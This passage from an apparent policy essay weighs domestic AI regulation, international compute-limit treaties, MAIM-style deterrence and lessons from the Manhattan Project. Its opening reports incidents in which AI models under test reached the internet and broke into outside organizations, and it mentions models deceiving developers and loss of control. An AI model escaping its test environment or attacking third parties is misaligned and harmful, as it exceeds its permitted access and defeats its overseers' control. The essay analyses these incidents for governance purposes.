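The incidents were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected ones, or about one in 23,500. But the review looked specifically for models that could get onto the internet from inside a test, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), so it didn't cover every kind of misbehavior. Lowenstein Sandler concludes that two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern," but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

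These incidents bear on Abiri's third assumption because they show that fast development can harm security without any help from a rival. They don't show whether that harm outweighs the benefits. A model that can break into Hugging Face could also help an American company find its own weak points before someone else does. The incidents also don't show that a lack of regulation caused them, since there are no similar, tightly regulated labs to compare. All of them happened during tests of dangerous abilities, and many safety laws would require more of those tests, so a badly written law could lead to more break-ins.

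The METR report makes a stronger case for one particular rule. OpenAI decided which questions and dates the investigators could cover, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators didn't examine OpenAI's plans to fix the problem, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable." METR praises OpenAI's openness and stands by its findings, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report.

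An air-crash investigator doesn't have to worry whether the airline will invite her back. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved. A company can grant all of this voluntarily, as OpenAI granted some of it, but only a law can make a reluctant company do so.

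### Rules without a federal law

Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI, so the binding rules come from the states and Europe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315.

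The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

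California's law was already in force when the break-ins happened, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Publishing a safety plan evidently doesn't guarantee that it works. The law's reporting duty covers loss of control of a model when someone dies or is injured, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that causes no physical harm might fit neither description. Changing the definition of a reportable incident would probably be the first step toward covering another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

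### The best replies

Critics of domestic rules are right that American law doesn't bind Chinese labs. The European law partly avoids this problem, since it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including a Chinese one. But no domestic law can control what a foreign developer does in its own laboratory, and a model that people have already downloaded is hard to recall. Abiri's evidence that AI spreads quickly also weakens his own case. If rivals can match any advance within months, American rules sacrifice little advantage, but they also delay a dangerous ability by only a few months.

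Governments can also write bad rules. Abiri himself cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks, some of which stopped offering mortgages. Legislators can make additional mistakes with AI. Many of their proposals apply only above a fixed amount of compute, but Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. To the extent that such savings come from better methods rather than cheaper chips, developers need less and less compute to build a dangerous model, and a threshold that covers the right models today will miss some of them later. A legislature can lower the threshold, but the law then covers smaller companies that can less easily afford lawyers.

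A narrower reply to the July incidents is that a security failure calls for better security. OpenAI needed to keep its agents apart, and Anthropic needed a test environment that wasn't connected to the internet. Neither problem obviously requires a general AI law, and both companies have good reasons to fix them, since customers don't want to buy software from a firm whose models hack third parties. Anthropic also searched its records and published what it found without a court order.

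This reply works against a broad licensing system, which would cover far more than test environments, but less well against security standards, incident reporting and independent investigation. The public knows about the three Anthropic incidents because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish them. If another company has had similar incidents and kept quiet, its victims may be unaware of them, as two of Anthropic's were.

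## The case for agreed international limits

Because no country's laws can control a foreign laboratory, some people want the American and Chinese governments to limit AI development together. They usually argue from the dangers of AI, which does little to persuade people who fear China more. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start instead from the fear of falling behind. They argue that if the assumptions that lead people like Aschenbrenner to favor a race are true, a race would be self-defeating.

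### The Manhattan Trap

One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either, but they think anyone who accepts both should also accept four conclusions:

- A country that gets close to superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to attack.
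- A system powerful enough to be decisive is also unusually hard to keep under control.
- If the country does keep control, the few people in charge of the system could take over at home.
- Every government would prefer that nobody raced, so each will hold back if it trusts the others to do the same.

To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to defeat China's nuclear deterrent, which creates a danger of war. If the Chinese government expected to lose its deterrent, it might attack American data centers and chip factories first, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope to keep the war limited.

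Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for an American project to avoid this danger. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States has nobody to race against. China might not know how close the project was to succeeding, but a project of that size would use enormous amounts of electricity, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is close, and the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work doesn't exist. Better security at American labs wouldn't help much either, because China would keep up if its spies could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

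This argument is clever, but a country needs much less confidence to race than to start a war. Washington might fund a crash program because it sees a one-in-five chance that superintelligence will be decisive, much as a family insures its house against a fire it doesn't expect. China would need to be much surer before it bombed a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. That is some evidence that attacking seems a natural move, although players in a war game don't face the consequences of a real attack.

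The argument about control is stronger. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore requires very fast progress, which would leave engineers little time to check whether safety methods that worked on one system still worked on its much more capable successor. A race would add the usual pressure to neglect safety. Aschenbrenner can't easily object, because he predicts this kind of speed. But Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, and someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept their reasoning and race anyway.

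Katzke and Futerman also expect a successful American project to undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. American voters should worry about that, but it doesn't fit well with the assumption that governments care most about survival. A president who controlled a superintelligence might survive the loss of liberal democracy, and the Chinese Communist Party doesn't face this risk because China isn't a liberal democracy.

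### How much trust an agreement needs

Katzke and Futerman concede that even a rational government might knowingly risk human extinction. In their example, the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Warning it that everyone could die wouldn't change its decision, because it has already taken that risk into account. To change the decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

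They think it could, because they see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does. In their example of a trust dilemma, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even quite poor inspections could provide that much confidence.

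The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. Suppose a country that raced alone got 9 points and the one it overtook lost 50. Holding back would then make sense only for a government about 98 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. Someone who believes in a decisive advantage has reason to choose numbers like these. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race between two countries might well end in war or extinction, so one point is far too high a payoff for racing together. Lowering it would reduce the confidence needed. The two sides would then disagree about whether losing the race is much worse than being in one, which game theory can't settle.

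The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who wants America to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman point out that the dominant view in Washington favors a general technological lead, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Trump can want more data centers and better chips without accepting either of Katzke and Futerman's assumptions. Their argument is much stronger against the Commission's crash program.

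### What the proposals would limit

People have been drafting treaties to limit AI since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A much stricter and more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would also have to move any group of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster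 of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

These limits are very low. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the maximum MIRI proposes. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 100 times that maximum. People could go on using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones above the maximum.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise make the compute limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. After five years, an ordinary home computer could do what 16 H100s do now. Inspecting every home computer would be impossible, and Scher and colleagues don't want that, so the draft would control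 or prohibit work on more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread across many locations. It would still permit narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

Another group would rather slow AI down than stop it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A," a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the deal in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). AI research would proceed at a more ordinary pace, and companies would publish how they train their models. The technology would spread widely, so that other companies and countries could catch up. In the mid-2030s development would pause at AI that outperforms the best human experts, and stay paused until alignment was solved.

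If Plan A's deal collapsed, the world might by then have 10 or 100 times as much compute, so a new race would be even faster than the one the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants the countries to destroy any data centers they have built since signing if that happens. A summary of the interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes kill switches that the rival controls. It also suggests that the United States build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centers without bloodshed. Putting the newest American data centers in Mongolia might be hard to justify to American voters.

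Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is mostly about how a compute limit should end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to one, and that none of them can remotely shut down another's chips.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training compute, chip clusters and some research | The pace of AI research, with a pause in the mid-2030s | Training compute |
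| Threshold | Approval above 10^22 operations, ban above 10^24 | AI that outperforms top human experts | A cap that rises as members meet agreed conditions |
| First members | United States and China | United States and China | NATO countries and China |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and, in emergencies, cyber or military attacks | Each country regulates its own companies; new data centers are lost if the deal fails | Mainly damage to a violator's reputation |
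| Exit | 12 months' notice | Pause continues until researchers solve alignment | Five-year term; 4 months' notice in extraordinary circumstances |

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) would put off most of the bargaining. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, he wants governments to define a specific, verifiable sign that AI progress is taking off. When that sign appeared, they would hold a global convention on subjects including AI safety, resources in space, the protection of democracy and rights for digital beings. No country would have to give up anything in advance, which makes the idea easier to accept now. But the country in the lead may be least willing to bargain when the convention meets.

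Other proposals would reserve the dangerous work for a single international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes versions in which only that laboratory could train models using more than 10^23 or 10^24 operations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project would be more legitimate than an American one and would limit the power of any single country. Such a project would also concentrate much power in one institution.

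The loosest option is a détente, a general easing of tension between the superpowers that would include arms control for AI. This might be the easiest to start, since neither side has to accept a numerical limit in advance. But negotiators would eventually have to set one, and the disagreements about thresholds and inspections would come back.

### Cheating and the American lead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think a joint pause might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. These estimates explain why MIRI wants worldwide enforcement and why every proposal has to deal with secret projects.

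A strict limit makes cheating more rewarding. Under MIRI's draft, legal AI would improve very little, so a modest secret project could soon be ahead of everyone. Under Plan A, companies would continue improving their models in the open with most of the world's chips. Kokotajlo thinks a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with them. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* reports that his group overwhelmingly expects a secret Chinese project to fail if verification works as planned. But Plan A permits far more powerful AI and far more compute, so the damage would be greater if a country broke the deal openly.

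The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI leaves existing chips intact, and they recognize that a country that defied it could quickly put those chips back to use. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the milder approach partly to preserve the safe use of today's AI.

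Even if all sides kept to an agreement, the United States would have to give something up. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft would give up the technological lead. Plan A goes further and makes letting other countries catch up one of its aims. Someone who thinks that only the lead protects the free world from a Chinese superintelligence would see this as surrender.

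China could object that MIRI's limit favors the United States. American companies would keep the stronger models they had already trained, while China would have promised not to build equivalents. The American advantage in new models would shrink, however, because the limit is low enough for developers in both countries to reach. Neither government will sign unless it thinks the danger of continuing development outweighs what it gives up. Sharing today's technology might make the agreement fairer, but it would also give China the abilities Washington has spent years trying to deny it.

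### Who would enforce the limits

MIRI's draft agreement would create a powerful regulator for most of the world, as critics of international agreements often fear, but it would have little power over the United States and China. Those two countries would make up the Executive Council, at least initially, and the council would act by unanimous consent. Either country could apparently block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

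The other would then have to respond on its own. The draft lets members act on credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence. They could start with trade restrictions and visa bans, and in an emergency they could launch a targeted cyber or military attack, which the council would review. Smaller countries have no veto on the council, so the United States might bomb a data center in one of them under rules that country had little part in writing.

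Katzke and Futerman think enforcement like this would mostly be unnecessary, since a government that understood the danger wouldn't want to cheat. Their argument relies on the trust dilemma again, and it also assumes that every government with enough chips agrees about the danger, which is much less likely once the agreement has to cover the whole world.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it was doing so. The lack of a single global regulator might make the plan easier to accept for a president who opposes "globalist regulation". However, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would see what computers were doing but contains no real procedures for making decisions. If American inspectors consider a Chinese training run too dangerous and the Chinese inspectors don't, the two governments need some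 way to decide whether it may continue.

Ordinary people might also worry about surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that home computers hardly matter at present, because even a government that enlisted 5 or 10 percent of the world's computers couldn't do it secretly. Plan A accepts that this could change if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, and in that case would consider limiting production or redesigning consumer chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

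MIRI's draft would involve closer monitoring of researchers, including interviews and whistleblower programs. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison is fair if superintelligence really is close. If it isn't, the agreement would restrict researchers to prevent a dictatorship that was not a real threat.

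### The benefits lost, and how the limits would end

People would lose some benefits of AI under any of these agreements. The loss would be smallest at first, because companies would still have years of work putting existing models to use. Kokotajlo expects changes on the scale of the internet over the next 20 years even if AI stopped improving now. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, and under Plan A the world economy could still double every year. MIRI's halt could last for decades. It would exempt narrow medical AI, but patients could still die waiting for drugs that a better model would have helped discover.

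Whether the loss is worth it depends mainly on the risk. Scher and colleagues assume a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which would justify giving up a great deal. Someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 might reasonably reject a halt that lasted a generation. A lower estimate of the risk could justify a shorter delay, but that would give researchers less time. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

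The members would also have to decide when to lift the limits. Finke reviewed earlier arms and environmental agreements and found that none specified what success would end the whole treaty. This is a serious gap for AI, because the limits are meant to be temporary and companies stand to make large profits once the limits end.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. These are sensible goals but poor legal tests. Finke warns that companies would work hard to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not their models had become safe, while someone who wanted the limits to continue might work equally hard to keep the condition from being met. He considers using the absence of AI accidents as a test, but a saboteur could cause one on purpose,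 and a good record under strict limits doesn't prove that AI would be safe without them.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement that would impose limits immediately while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Members would then have to accept the conditions, agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. This is more realistic than asking governments to define safe superintelligence today. But a country that wanted to start racing again could refuse every set of conditions and wait for the agreement to end. MIRI's draft has the opposite weakness because fundamental changes need consensus, so either superpower could keep the limits in place after they had stopped being useful.

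The two proposals also differ on how quickly a country could leave. Finke recommends four months' notice because that is how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. If a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to compete, the members would have time to respond. MIRI would require twelve months, during which the other members could make sure the departing country lacked the means to build superintelligence. The departing country would have to cooperate, and it is hard to picture the United States or China doing so after deciding to leave.

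### Support for a slower pace

Some of the people building frontier AI now favor slowing down. In the 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman criticize, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority." Finke reports that by the World Economic Forum of January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter in support of pacing, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

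Executives who say this deserve some credit, since a real slowdown would cost their companies money. A skeptic could answer that a slowdown might also protect companies already ahead. Plan A would test the executives' sincerity, because it would require them to publish their methods and let competitors catch up.

None of this shows that any government is willing to sign a treaty. MIRI's researchers say the political will for their draft doesn't exist, and they propose starting with much smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. Later they would warn each other about major training runs and jointly test inspection methods. Binding limits would come only after that. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's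 National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, also proposes starting smaller, with talks between officials and technical experts from the two countries.

Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects American rules to slow Chinese developers too, because they build largely on American progress. If he is right, there is less of a choice to make between domestic rules and an agreement than it seems, because the domestic rules would be the opening offer. But a president who made that offer would need help. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

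Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like its proposal will happen. Kokotajlo estimates that the world would still face about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if that happened, but he recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

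## The case for deterrence in place of treaties

Some people prefer deterrence to treaties because it requires less of governments. A treaty requires two governments to agree on what to limit and then keep their word for years, whereas deterrence only requires each to believe that the other would act against it.

The best-known plan of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

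### How MAIM would work

One reason Katzke and Futerman give for not racing to build superintelligence is that a rival would be tempted to attack the project. MAIM relies on the same temptation to deter both sides. If the United States started such a project, China might sabotage it for fear that the Americans would use the superintelligence to dominate China or would lose control of it. American officials can foresee this, so they don't start, and Chinese officials hold back for the same reasons.

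Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to disable that the superpowers are already in this position. A rival could begin with covert interference and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. Escalating gradually would give the other government chances to back down.

Under MAD, a country threatened to destroy its attacker's cities in response to a nuclear attack, which nobody could fail to notice. MAIM would require a country to act before anyone had harmed it, based on its own estimate of what a foreign laboratory was about to achieve. Small mistakes would do much less harm than under MAD, though, since developers can repeat a ruined training run.

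The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan wouldn't cut off the supply. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to keep competing with China without trying to dominate it.

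### What regulators would have to do

Hendrycks and colleagues would require developers to test their safeguards and would hold them liable for harm, but they don't want a licensing system. The threat of foreign sabotage would take the place of a legal cap on what AI can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want only limited security at AI labs. They think labs should be able to keep out terrorists and stop disloyal employees, but consider it implausible to make them proof against a superpower, and dangerous to try. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains that this is dangerous because a rival that could no longer sabotage a project quietly could threaten only missile strikes. Aschenbrenner would give Congress nearly the opposite advice, since he wants researchers to work at a secure site under constant monitoring.

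Under MAIM, a government that can see what its rival is building is less likely to attack a harmless project. A law requiring companies to disclose their largest projects would therefore help more than one capping the size of their models.

But limits on capability are hard to avoid altogether. If Washington and Beijing recognize a red line, each has to keep its own companies from crossing it. If an American company crossed the line and the president had no legal power to stop it, enforcement would be left to Chinese saboteurs. The executive order of June 2026 doesn't even require companies to show the government their models. MAIM therefore seems to require domestic law that goes further than testing and liability.

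### Whether anyone could see the red line

David Abecassis compares MAIM with deterrence theory in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which MIRI published as his own view and not the institute's. His example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan, where the red line is the start of a large attack. That line is clear because an invasion fleet is hard to mistake for anything else, and Abecassis doubts that AI offers one as clear.

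Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. He expects such an effort to take months and be noticeable from outside. Abecassis replies that the effort might move faster than a foreign government could react, and that waiting for it to begin leaves very little room for error. AI also takes over research gradually, so a company could approach full automation without giving its rivals an obvious moment to object. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

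Drawing the line earlier, at models *able* to automate research, wouldn't make it much clearer. Developers often can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Chinese spies would find it even harder to judge from abroad whether an American model had crossed the line.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because without inspections a government doesn't know when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten harmless data centers, or targets unrelated to AI, until the other side let inspectors in. But governments tend to resist blackmail, and anyone who got information this way would have to check it very carefully.

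### Whether sabotage would do lasting damage

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means convincing a rival that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment means convincing the rival that even a successful project wouldn't be worth the consequences. Denial is usually less likely to escalate, but under MAIM it would work only if saboteurs could stop the project.

Abecassis doubts that they could. Developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier version of the model. A country's AI chips may also be of different types and belong to different companies, so a single attack is unlikely to destroy most of them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of its potential targets. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued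 more slowly. He admits the sample is limited.

Delay might not be enough. Finke put the American lead at about seven months. If a Chinese attack set American developers back four months, they would still be three months ahead, and China would have to attack again before they finished. American saboteurs could meanwhile delay the Chinese project by just as much.

*Against racing to AGI* also concludes that deterrence would slow AI down without stopping it permanently, but argues that this is partly an advantage, because countries that deter each other both slow down, unlike countries in a race. The extra time would be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. However, a delay of a few months would do less to reassure a government that still expected its rival to dominate it.

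A government that expected to gain lasting dominance might also accept a delay to its AI project. Abecassis thinks its rivals would then have to threaten punishment well beyond the project, which would make escalation more likely. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that even the prospect of mutual destruction might not deter a government that feared losing its sovereignty more. Abecassis grants, however, that leaders are often cautious and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them.

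### Whether anyone would attack

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM would work in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay and a working paper from the research organization RAND when they say it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Officials who consider superintelligence science fiction are especially unlikely to take that risk. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a visible intelligence explosion might lead a government to do so again.

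*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that could make a country attack before its rival gets AGI. The newsletter Import AI reports that RAND's research found the danger greatest when leaders believe in powerful AI. This is awkward for MAIM, because leaders won't make credible threats to prevent superintelligence unless they believe in it, and if they do, they might carry out those threats. Persuading leaders to take superintelligence seriously therefore strengthens deterrence but also makes war more likely.

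In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not they have heard of MAIM, so it is better to channel that temptation into a stable arrangement. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MAIM would introduce threats into a peaceful situation, but it is weaker against Abecassis, who also expects governments to act and doubts that the result would be stable.

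Abecassis would keep the threats but draw the red line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute. These are easier to see, but the world would also have to give up some useful AI. His idea resembles MIRI's draft treaty but relies more on threats.

Other researchers propose making attacks less tempting. Under a strategy that RAND calls "AGI Rideout," the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without slowing its own progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and reassurance. Governments can't sensibly pursue both resilience and MAIM, because MAIM works only as long as each side's projects are easy to disable.

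### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

James Fearon thinks China has little reason to fear American domination, because AI probably won't free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His essay is one of five in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

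Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now even the United States can't safely invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. A country that AI had made enormously rich would still face this problem when confronting a weaker nuclear power.

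That country could escape it only by destroying its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or by building a nearly perfect defense. A surprise attack would involve thousands of steps that all had to go right together, and the country couldn't rehearse them against the real target. The enemy could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or even move its missile submarines into large lakes. The defense would have to stop missiles that changed course unpredictably, as well as nuclear weapons that didn't arrive by missile.

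Intelligence alone wouldn't remove these difficulties. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice without learning how the coin landed. A president considering a first strike would also want to know the odds of success, and any AI's estimate would rest on simulations that nobody could check against a real nuclear war.

Fearon refuses to argue about a machine that can do anything physics allows. He calls that debate "Calvinball," after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that people speculating about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to be certain, but it isn't evidence that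 a first strike would work. Anyone who wants to launch a crash program or bomb a data center because a first strike might work should have such evidence.

Even if Fearon is right, leaders might not believe him. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they think AI can do. Fearon accepts that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces until governments adapted, and that adapting could create new dangers. He considers a planned first strike unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

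Fearon expects the worst effects of AGI on security to come from terrorists who use it to make biological weapons, and from propaganda that destroys public trust. If he is right, nonproliferation may be the most useful part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy. He says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could become a threat in their own right, so his argument wouldn't reassure a Chinese government that expected the Americans to lose control of their AI.

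### Whether faster development would be safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments have to guess how far their rivals have got. If they guess wrong, they may arm or attack needlessly. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore argues that a quick, open move to AGI could be safer than a slow, secretive one. AGI might then help governments avoid some misunderstandings, for example by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade.

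Kreps's argument depends heavily on the race being "open." She assumes governments can see published test results, the amount of compute in use and similar signs of progress, and she concedes a country that reveals these things may lose out to one that doesn't. A fast race in secret would keep the uncertainty she fears and leave less time to correct mistakes. The history also fits her argument poorly, because both superpowers developed nuclear weapons very quickly between 1945 and 1962, and the crises happened anyway.

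Kreps also places full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who thinks speed itself is the danger, predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that competition was already making companies cut corners. By 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed a release for many months. Better testing methods explain part of the change, but Brundage thinks competition does too.

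Kreps and Brundage disagree about how fast AI should develop, but both want outsiders to see more of what companies are doing. Kreps would rely largely on voluntary disclosure, while Brundage wants common safety standards, with audits to check compliance. A government could start by requiring audits at home, without waiting for a treaty or threatening anyone's data centers.

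## What the Manhattan Project shows about racing

People who want the United States to race China to AGI often cite the Manhattan Project as a race that America won. After Trump declared in July 2025 that America would win the AI race, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) recalled how the project "beat the Nazis to the atomic bomb." The Nazis had stopped trying to build a bomb three years before the project succeeded. The Americans didn't know that for most of the war, and they carried on after they found out. Anyone who argues for an AI version of the project has to account for both facts.

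### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because he saw that it might lead to a bomb. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split. Within weeks several physicists realized that the splitting might spread from atom to atom. By the end of April 1939 German officials had held a secret meeting on the subject, and the war office had started a secret project.

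That August, Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt. The letter achieved less than its fame suggests. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes three years in which a badly run committee oversaw the American work and spent about $15 million. When British scientists sent a report on how to build a bomb, the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, had to fly to America to find out why nobody had replied. Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942 and final approval in December, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a study for Congress.

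The physicists who joined the project were afraid of Germany, which had some of the best scientists in the world. Otto Frisch, a refugee who helped start the British program, assumed that some German had already thought of the bomb, since the idea was fairly obvious. In 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls wrote that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. This is an argument for deterrence, which doesn't require finishing first. If the Allies had built a bomb a year after Germany, they would have been in terrible danger for that year but could still have deterred Hitler afterward. The argument for racing to superintelligence, by contrast, usually assumes that finishing second is worth very little.

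Until the summer of 1942, the German and American projects had achieved similar results, according to the Deutsches Museum. That June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, consulted the physicists in his search for new weapons. Werner Heisenberg, who led the German project, told a military delegation that he was skeptical, and the Germans gave up the idea of a bomb (Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*). Officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry was already short of workers and materials. Speer continued to support research into reactors.

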